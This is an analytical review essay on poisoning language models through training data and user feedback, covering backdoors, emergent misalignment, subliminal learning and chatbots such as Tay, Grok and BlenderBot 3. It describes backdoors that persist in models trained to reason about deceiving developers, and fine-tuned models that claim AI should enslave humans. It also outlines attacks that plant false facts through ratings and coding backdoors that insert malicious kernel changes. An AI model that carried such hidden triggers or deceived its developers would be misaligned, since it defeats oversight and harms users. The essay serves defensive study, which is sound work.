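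As in the toy road-sign classifier, training on examples without the trigger does little to change the weight on it. But this does not explain why some backdoors persisted more than others. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that the researchers had trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive their developers. In the latter, the backdoor persisted even when the researchers had trained the models to leave the reasoning out.

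Researchers later studied whether a developer could at least detect such a model. Halloran and Bhatt describe early work in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, could detect the behaviour. In subsequent tests, the probes were brittle and their performance depended heavily on the poisoning rate.

### Narrow bad examples, broad hostility

In all the attacks above, the poison contains the behaviour the attacker wants. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a case in which it does not, and named their paper after it, *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its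 answers were of this kind, while the original model gave none.

The flawed code alone did not make the model hostile. Training on the same answers did not have that effect when the requests explained that the code was for a lesson on computer security. One explanation is that training strengthens whatever tendency would make all 6,000 answers likely. A general willingness to harm the user fits the secretly flawed answers as well as a narrow habit of writing bad code does, but it fits poorly with giving a teacher the flawed code they asked for.

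No trigger is necessary, but an attacker can add one. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the model was also hostile in conversation only with the trigger.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with other narrow datasets, which contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The resulting models gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

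Every answer in the original experiment's fine-tuning set was bad, so the experiment does not show that a few insecure programs in a large, varied dataset would turn a model hostile. The more direct danger is to a developer who fine-tunes a model for one specialised job on data that is bad throughout, whether or not an attacker is responsible.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Inspecting the data could reveal insecure code or bad medical advice. But in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe a trait that passes through data in which a reader would find nothing wrong. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from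 12% before fine-tuning.

Hostility passed from one model to another in the same way. A teacher model that had become hostile through training on insecure code produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the filtered lists still gave some hostile answers.

The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. Let $\Theta_0$ be the parameters of the original model and $\Theta_0 + \Delta$ those of the teacher. To keep the mathematics short, suppose that a model's output is the weighted sum $\Theta \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists the features of the input. The student starts at $\Theta_0$ and learns to copy the teacher's output by reducing half the squared difference between them. One step of size $\eta$ changes its parameters by

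$$\eta\,(\Delta \cdot \phi)\,\phi$$

and the product of this change with $\Delta$ is $\eta\,(\Delta \cdot \phi)^2$, which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any input therefore cannot move the student against the direction in which the teacher changed.

Suppose the first of two parameters controls the preference for owls, the teacher changed by $\Delta = (1, 0.5)$, and a list of numbers has the features $\phi = (0.2, 1)$. Then $\Delta \cdot \phi$ is 0.7, and with a step size of 0.1 the student's parameters change by $(0.014, 0.07)$. The student's preference for owls rises slightly, although the list has nothing to do with owls, because the two kinds of output share parameters. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for a single small step in real networks. The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different parameters from the teacher, because the gap between the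 models is then no longer $\Delta$. In their experiments, traits usually did not pass between models with different origins.

An attacker using this method would need a teacher built from the same model as the victim's, which limits its use. Many developers train on text from other models, but Alpaca, for example, learned from an OpenAI model with a different origin, so it probably would not pick up traits this way. An attacker can easily get a matching teacher when the victim fine-tunes a public model, and a filter that checks the meaning of the text would not detect the attack.

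### Downloaded models

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, put a backdoor into an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). According to Digital Trends, the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She first trained the model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, even when a user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on another person's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise.

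This was a demonstration, not a controlled study. Digital Trends gives no success rate, number of test prompts or comparison with a clean model, and does not name the model sizes behind the claim about larger models. Paxton-Fear's ten examples are hard to compare with the 260 that Yan and colleagues needed before their extra line of code began to appear, because she controlled the whole training run. In Yan and colleagues' study, the attacker's examples were mixed with more than 50,000 clean ones, and the attacker could not change how the developer trained the model. Paxton-Fear's result is therefore better evidence of the price of making a poisoned model than of the difficulty of poisoning somebody else's.

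AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar demonstration on five open-weight models. The trigger was a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The backdoored models added a potentially malicious change to every such file and behaved normally on all other tasks in the test. This is also a company's account of its own work, not an independent evaluation.

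There is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, according to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026). But Semgrep also argues that nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters well enough to predict its behaviour, so a poisoned model might go unnoticed.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that the ability to reverse engineer a model is the wrong thing to ask for. On this view users need a verified record of where the model came from, training that others can reproduce, and a way to tell whether somebody has altered the file. Semgrep also calls for records of origin and independent checks, so the two disagree less about the remedy than about the diagnosis. A checksum would expose a stranger's altered copy of a well-known model. It would not expose poison that was already in the data when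 the original publisher trained it. An outside auditor usually can't search for that poison either, because, as *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out, the auditor may have the model's parameters but not its training data.

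## Chatbots that learn from hostile users

If a chatbot learns from its users, anyone who talks to it can supply training examples. The best-known case is Microsoft's Tay, but there isn't enough public evidence to establish that Tay's users changed the model itself.

### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit designed Tay to chat like a young American woman. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, they built it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise from Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". The whole episode took a week:

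- 23 March 2016: Microsoft released Tay. At 11 a.m., the first thread about it appeared on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016) reports that it denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known female game developer.
- 24 March: Just after midnight, Tay posted that it needed sleep. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* puts the shutdown 16 hours after the launch. Microsoft deleted some of the posts and blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", a statement that appears in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.
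- 25 March: Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and described the cause as a "coordinated attack".
- 30 March: Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during a test. Tay posted about drugs, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second.

Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgar language (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*). Tay's successor, Zo, which was active until 2019, broke off conversations about politics and religion.

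### Repetition, recent messages and lasting change

People often say that Twitter users "taught" Tay to be offensive. This could mean that Tay repeated text on request, that it reused recent messages, or that training on users' messages changed the model. Only the last is training data poisoning.

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user wrote next, as Walker (2016) explained the day after the launch. The Verge (2016) looked through more than 96,000 of Tay's posts and found that many of the nastiest were copied this way. Copying required no learning, and Microsoft could have prevented it by removing the command.

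A chatbot can also reuse recent messages without being asked to repeat them. It might store users' sentences and send one as a reply to somebody else, or keep earlier messages in the text it reads before answering. Spokane Public Radio (2016) describes Tay roughly this way, as a program designed to watch what people wrote online and repeat it. This could explain some of the posts that nobody had asked Tay to repeat. Tay told someone who asked whether the Holocaust had happened that it was made up, and it brought up Hitler when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, although that conversation had been unremarkable until then. But these answers might also have come from the public data Tay was built on, without any hostile user's involvement.

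A lasting change would mean that Microsoft's software trained the model on users' messages while Tay was online. The model would then give offensive answers even to people who never raised the subject, and would keep doing so after Microsoft deleted the stored messages. Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes this kind of learning, saying that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. Microsoft also said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". However, the promise on Tay's website continues "so the experience can be more personalized for you", and a stored profile of each user would be enough to personalize the chat.

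Each of these posts could have occurred without a lasting change to the model. To show such a change, Microsoft would have had to ask the same neutral questions of copies saved before and after the launch, with all stored conversations removed. In its apology, Microsoft did not report such a test, identify the weakness that the users exploited, or say whether the model's parameters changed during those 16 hours.

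The phrase "coordinated attack" also suggests more planning than the forum posts do. Exploring Possibility Space argues that people on /pol/ provoked Tay more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked.

Tay is therefore weak evidence of training data poisoning, even though NIST's taxonomy counts it as the first real-world case. It is much better evidence that large numbers of hostile users will arrive within hours. If a developer trained a model on a day of such conversations without filtering them, the training set would contain a lot of poisoned data.

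### Lee Luda's private messages

A chatbot can also pick up offensive language from people who never meant to influence it. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. But in January 2021, people complained about its vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist replies.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained the algorithms of its chatbot, Lee Luda, on about 9.4 billion private KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 people. It had collected the messages through two of its other apps. Lee Luda replied by selecting a message from a database of 100 million sent by women in their twenties. It could therefore give an offensive reply without having learned from hostile users, by repeating a sentence that somebody had once sent to a friend or partner. Filtering the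 database would have removed that sentence.

This is contamination, because the people who wrote the messages did not know that a chatbot would use them. South Korea's data protection regulator found that mentioning "New Service Development" in the apps' terms did not amount to consent. Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. It had also published models on GitHub with 1,431 messages that revealed details such as names and places. The regulator found eight violations of privacy law and, in April 2021, imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, or about $92,900. The ruling concerned the use of personal data, so it does not establish how much of the offensive language came from the database.

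### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 to study how a chatbot could learn from the public. Adults in the United States could talk to it, rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and explain what was wrong with a bad one. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do. A safety classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. If either flagged a message, the chatbot changed the subject.

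The chatbot produced offensive replies within days anyway. Fortune (2022) reported on a screenshot that appeared to show it describing Jews as overrepresented among the super rich. Futurism wrote that the chatbot had "learned to be a racist conspiracist" in a weekend. This cannot be right if Shuster and colleagues' description is accurate, because they planned to train on users' conversations in large batches and state that "the model is not updated online". If so, the replies must have come from text the model trained on before release, web pages it found while answering, or the conversation itself.

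In a note on the release (Meta AI, 2022), Joelle Pineau, who led fundamental AI research at Meta, defended the public test as important for building better systems. She reported that the company had collected 70,000 conversations and that users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate. If that is a share of all 260,000 messages covered by the feedback, users flagged about 290 replies. But users who deliberately provoke an offensive reply have little reason to flag it, so the true number of inappropriate replies may be higher.

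Meta's researchers expected some users to give dishonest feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues report that 31% of users' messages in a sample of real conversations were poor quality. Of these, 42% (about 13% of all messages in the sample) were rude or inappropriate.

They then tested whether a developer can learn from honest users while ignoring trolls. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

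To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the data into parts and checked each part with a model trained on the others. The trust in a label is the probability that this model gives to it. One method combines trust in the message with trust in the person:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot (\text{trust in this label}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{average trust in the user's other labels})$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the developer removes every message that scores below 0.5. A message whose label has a trust of 0.7 scores 0.8 if the user's other labels average 0.9, so the developer keeps it. If the other labels average 0.2, the message scores 0.45 and the developer removes it. The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test messages.

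| Method | No trolls | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious messages and users | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove every false label, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to repeat their behaviour. Removing suspicious users was too crude on its own, since even trolls gave some correct labels.

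The "gaslight" trolls wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe. Every removal method in the table, except the one that used the true answers, made the classifier worse than ordinary training did. Honest users had supplied no correctly labelled examples of these messages, so the checking model had little basis for spotting the false labels. When it judged messages one at a time, it found 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the messages it flagged were honest. Ju and colleagues regard this kind of troll as realistic and the problem as unsolved.

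### Grok and live posts

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted praise of Hitler and other antisemitic messages in July 2025. The posts resembled Tay's, but xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, rather than learning from users. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes the company as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update, which was active for 16 hours, brought back old instructions that made Grok more susceptible to the X posts it read while answering, including extremist ones.

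On this account, hostile text affected Grok while it was answering, as in prompt injection, so xAI could fix the problem by removing the instructions.

This is the company's own account of its failure, and outsiders cannot fully check it. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), Czopek reports that xAI had also recently told Grok in its public instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She argues that Grok's training probably played a role along with the material it collected. Both explanations can be true, because instructions and live posts can trigger a hateful answer, and training also affects how readily the model writes one.

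### How ratings reach the next model

A developer can train a chatbot on conversations in several ways, which give users different amounts of control over what the chatbot learns. One is to train it to imitate what people write. Shuster and colleagues point out that this works when both sides talk in a similar way, as in casual chat. Imitation does not suit an assistant, because users do not want an assistant to answer them with questions and requests of its own. It also means that a user's insult can directly become an example of what the chatbot should write.

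Chatbots can learn from ratings instead. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often use ratings from ordinary users as well as paid raters. The service stores the prompt, the reply and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and from time to time the developer trains a new version of the model on many of these records. The user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the chatbot writes the reply.

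Some developers use the ratings to train a separate reward model, as in the attack by Rando and Tramèr. Hillel and colleagues mainly tested KTO, a method that trains the chatbot on the ratings directly. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, its loss is

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[r(x,y) - z_0(x)]\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\Theta}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The ratio compares the reply's probability under the model in training, $p_{\Theta}$, with its probability under the model before this training, $p_{\text{ref}}$. $z_0$ measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have moved overall, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

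At the start, $r$ and $z_0$ are both 0, so the loss is 0.5. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $z_0$ stays close to 0 and the model becomes twice as likely to write the reply. The loss falls to 0.483 if the user gave the reply a thumbs-up and rises to 0.517 if the user gave it a thumbs-down, whether or not the reply is true.

### False facts from one user's ratings

To spread a falsehood through these ratings, an attacker must first get the chatbot to write it. Hillel and colleagues had the simulated attacker ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then gave the false statement a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. In one version, the attacker added the question the false statement was meant to answer.

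A random choice helps the attacker, as a rough calculation shows. If the model gives the false reply with probability $p$, the attacker can upvote it only in that share of attempts, and each upvote has less effect as $p$ approaches 1. In a simplified case with two possible replies, the average effect is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. When the researchers tried the method on GPT-5, it gave the false reply 43% of the time, though they did not train it on the ratings.

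Researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary public dataset. They then tested the model without the request to choose at random, using both open-ended questions and questions that offered a true and a false option.

| Subject | False option chosen | False or insecure open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up animals | Rose from 5% to 65% | No clear effect |
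| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No clear effect |
| Programs with a security flaw | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not reveal the attack.

The success of the false financial news attack depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. Souly and colleagues found a similar result for backdoors, probably for the same reason.

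The attack was much less effective on open-ended questions. Even with 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000, the model did not state the false facts. In a preliminary run with 5,000 out of 10,000, it stated them in 16% of answers. These results matter more in practice because most people ask a chatbot open questions rather than giving it two answers to choose from. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, paired with the plain question, the model gave them in 93% of open-ended answers. The training method can therefore plant a false fact, but this is much harder for a user who can only rate replies.

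Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to make it produce a new claim.

The paper also claims that DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, produced comparable effects, but its figures are only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones. Both are far below the main two-option results for made-up animals and false news. This is some evidence that other training methods are vulnerable, but it doesn't show that they are equally so.

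The "one user" here is a simulated person who supplies hundreds of ratings, all of which reach the training set. The researchers used open models and did not attack a live service. They acknowledge that commercial chatbots may have safeguards they could not test.

### What batch training changes

If a chatbot trains continuously, a hostile user can see the effect of one message and adjust the next within minutes. Training in batches makes the attacker wait for a new version. It also gives the developer time to compare that version with the old one, and to keep the old one if something is wrong. However, batching does not remove the poisoned messages, and the comparison finds only problems the developer thinks to test for. A test for insults would probably have caught behaviour like Tay's, but it would miss a false claim about a little-known company.

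Combining many users' ratings dilutes the poison only on subjects that honest users also rate, as with the rare surname in the spam filter. Limiting the number of ratings used from each account would help more than a larger batch. If the developer used at most five ratings per account, the attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings.

Filters work well on openly abusive text, because a classifier can recognise an insult without knowing who wrote it or why. A polite falsehood or a working program with a security flaw is harder to detect. The attack by Hillel and colleagues leaves a trace, because the user's prompt already contains or describes the reply the user wants to reward. A developer could exclude such conversations from training, but would also lose some honest ones in which people asked the chatbot to choose between two drafts.

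Weighting ratings by a user's record can reveal a pattern that no single rating shows. In Ju and colleagues' main test, the best such method reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%, but their trolls were wrong most of the time. Someone who rates honestly on most subjects and lies about one would look far more trustworthy. The method also needs a history for each account, so it has little data to use when an attacker creates many new accounts.

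## Hateful and biased text in web corpora

A chatbot can be offensive before anyone uses it, because the web text it is trained on contains slurs, insults and stereotypes that nobody put there to influence a model. The model learns these through next-word prediction, the same process an attacker uses to plant a trigger.

### From word counts to stereotypes

Suppose that northerners and southerners in some country commit crimes at the same rate, but newspapers usually mention where a suspect comes from only if the suspect is a northerner. A model trains on these invented numbers of sentences:

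| Beginning of sentence | Continues "arrested" | Continues "promoted" |
|---|---|---|
| "The northerner was" | 30 | 10 |
| "The southerner was" | 10 | 30 |

If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "arrested" after "The northerner was", and these are the only two continuations, the loss on the first row is

$$-30 \log p - 10 \log (1 - p)$$

which is smallest when $p$ is 30/40, or 75%. For southerners the same calculation gives 25%. The model has learned the newspapers' habits accurately and, as a result, something false about the people.

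How a service picks words can widen the gap. If it always takes the most probable word, it writes "arrested" about every northerner and "promoted" about every southerner. Many services instead pick at random but favour likely words, for example by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which turns 75% into 90%.

A model learns slurs in the same way. If posts about a group often continue with an insult, the model learns to treat the insult as a likely next word. But a filter for hateful text would keep all 80 sentences in the example, because none of them is hateful.

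### Audits of C4 and LAION

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked for skewed associations of this kind in C4, which contains 365 million documents from one Common Crawl snapshot. They tested a question-answering model trained on C4 with 294,000 questions, such as which of two people, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Nothing in the questions indicated the answer, but the model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs.

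C4 had a similar skew. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the skew depends partly on which sources a developer chooses. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the text caused the model's bias.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in the dataset's images. Among images with crime-related words in their captions, people labeled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, people labeled Black 51% more often, and people labeled white 22% less often. The ethnicity labels are uncertain, since two human checkers agreed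 with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the software.

They then tested whether the data predicted models' behaviour. For more than 2,000 social roles, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in the captioned images with the gender bias of models trained on LAION data. A straight-line fit accounted for roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in bias. This is consistent with the word-count example, but it is a correlation, because nobody retrained the models on rebalanced data. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive.

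LAION's captions also contain openly hateful text. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on 16 million captions from LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-2B-en, a rate that implies about 8 million hateful captions in the full LAION-2B-en dataset. LAION provides a safety score for each image, but the score is not based on the caption. Of the images that passed the recommended threshold, 0.24% had captions that were probably hateful.

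Birhane and colleagues conclude that hateful content increases as datasets get larger. However, LAION's creators also accepted looser matches between image and caption in the larger dataset, so its size may not be the cause. The classifier is also imperfect, and gave a headline about government spending on illegal immigrants a 90% probability of being hateful.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. Each model chose a label for photographs of faces from a list that included "human being" and "criminal". The model trained on LAION-400M chose "criminal" for 21.2% of Black women's faces, and the one trained on LAION-2B-en did so for 41.3%. The small rise in hateful captions seems unlikely to explain a near doubling by itself. Ordinary crime reports could also contribute, because their captions can link a group with crime without containing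 hate speech.

### Models trained with and without toxic text

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often early language models wrote toxic text, meaning text rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They took 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web, had five models complete each one 25 times, and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. For half of the harmless beginnings, at least one of GPT-3's 25 completions was toxic. If every harmless beginning were equally likely to lead to toxic text, about 2.7% of individual completions would be toxic. These models had no post-training to make them safe assistants, so the figures do not describe current chatbots.

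About 4.3% of the documents in the training data of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, were toxic by the same measure. To test whether such text affects output, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, either non-toxic or toxic. The table shows how often at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

| Model | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
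| After more non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After more toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

This is causal evidence because the researchers chose the training text for each copy. But the non-toxic text did not erase what GPT-2 had already learned. Blocking the original model from generating any word on a list of slurs and swearwords helped even less, lowering the rate for harmless prompts only from 48% to 43%.

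GPT-4chan is a better-known example. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned a public language model on posts from /pol/, the board whose users provoked Tay, and the model learned to write similar posts. This was a demonstration with one model, so it doesn't show how much hateful text is needed to change a model's behavior.

Removing toxic text before any training is a cleaner test, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tried this on very small models. Toxic or hateful sentences made up 3.39% of the training text. Removing them significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences themselves were partly responsible for the bias.

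The researchers also had a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the larger model may have introduced its own biases. The polite sentences may also have preserved the same associations between groups and bad traits.

### What filters remove

These experiments support filtering, but they don't show how to do it. Most developers use simple rules that exclude particular websites or explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). C4's creators discarded every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

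Dodge and colleagues recovered the pages that the blocklist had removed. These made up about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. When they grouped a sample of these pages by topic, only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. They also checked a few dozen pages by hand and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

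The filter also affected dialects very unequally:

| Variety of English, as judged by software | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of the documents were in African American English. The removal rate implies that the share would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist. Dropping the blocklist would keep a lot more of this text, but it would still be rare. These estimates are rough because the dialect software was trained on tweets, not web pages.

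A more sophisticated filter can make the same mistake. Gehman and colleagues cite research in which detectors overrated the toxicity of text in African American English and of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) reported that language models became worse at predicting text by or about minority groups after detoxification.

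Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising toxic text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) contrasts this with filtering out medical knowledge. A model trained on little medical text can still recognise an unfamiliar term as medical. But the words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless ones, so the model needs examples to learn the difference.

Toxicity may also be harder to keep out of a model than technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering gave lasting protection against knowledge related to biological weapons, but models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content did not gain such lasting protection. One likely reason is that a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words but cannot easily work out a missing technical fact.

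*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) makes a separate case against filtering. It argues that, with enough computing power, models can learn language best from unfiltered data. A developer could accept this and still filter to avoid offensive output.

### Toxic data that made detoxification easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that some toxic pretraining data can make the finished model less toxic. They considered pretraining and post-training together, reasoning that few people now use a model straight after pretraining. (They are not the Li and colleagues who surveyed multi-modal models.)

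Their explanation starts from the fact that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activations, and some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

This is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

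Steering shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it generates text, and it does more damage when toxicity is entangled with other concepts. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medicine. Moving the activations 5 units against toxicity also moves them 4 units against medicine, so the model becomes worse at medical text. With an overlap of 0.2, they move only 1 unit against medicine. Li and colleagues proposed that training a model on more toxic text gives toxicity a more distinct direction, which a developer can then suppress with less damage.

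They first tested this on a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. As they added examples of the rarest patterns, the entanglement of those patterns fell towards the average for the other patterns.

They then trained several versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan's /pol/ board. The /pol/ posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Linear probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the version with the most /pol/ text. The gain was larger in a few parts of the network, which are the parts that steering uses.

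The next table compares the version with no 4chan text to the version with 10%. Toxicity is on a scale from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about minority groups, and RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts. The loss is for ordinary web text.

| Method | ToxiGen: 0% / 10% | RTP: 0% / 10% | Loss: 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
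| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Before detoxification, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. After detoxification with any method in the table, the same model was less toxic than the one trained only on C4. Toxicity after steering began to rise again when the share of 4chan text went above 10%.

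Steering also did more damage to the model trained with 4chan text, so comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates its advantage. It is fairer to compare versions with similar loss. Medium steering on the 10% model and strong steering on the C4 model both give a loss of nearly 2.9. At that loss, the 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. The results for DPO are more convincing, because toxicity fell on both tests with almost no difference in loss.

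Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 10% model. The test used only 200 prompts, so this difference could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues claim to settle whether developers should filter toxic data, but their experiment is too narrow for that. All the models were the same size, and they were weak, answering only 31% to 33% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test where guessing would get 25%. A larger network has more room to give rare concepts their own directions, so it might benefit less from extra toxic text. The clean data had already passed through C4's blocklist, so the experiment shows the effect of adding 4chan posts to a heavily filtered corpus, whereas most developers have to decide how much to remove from the ordinary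 web. Li and colleagues call a 25% share of toxic data exaggerated and say that developers should find the right amount by testing.

### What post-training removes and what it hides

Post-training reduces open abuse, but the model may still be able to produce it. Li and colleagues cite research in which DPO bypassed the mechanism behind toxic text but left it in place. They also cite work in which later fine-tuning largely removed a model's safety training, even when nobody intended it to.

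A model's judgements can also be prejudiced without containing offensive words. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from the study of human attitudes. They gave models text in African American English or standard English, without mentioning race, and compared the traits the models associated with the speaker. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), the models linked the dialect with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. They were comparatively favourable when a prompt named the race. Larger models were no less prejudiced against the dialect, and human-feedback training widened the gap between open and hidden bias.

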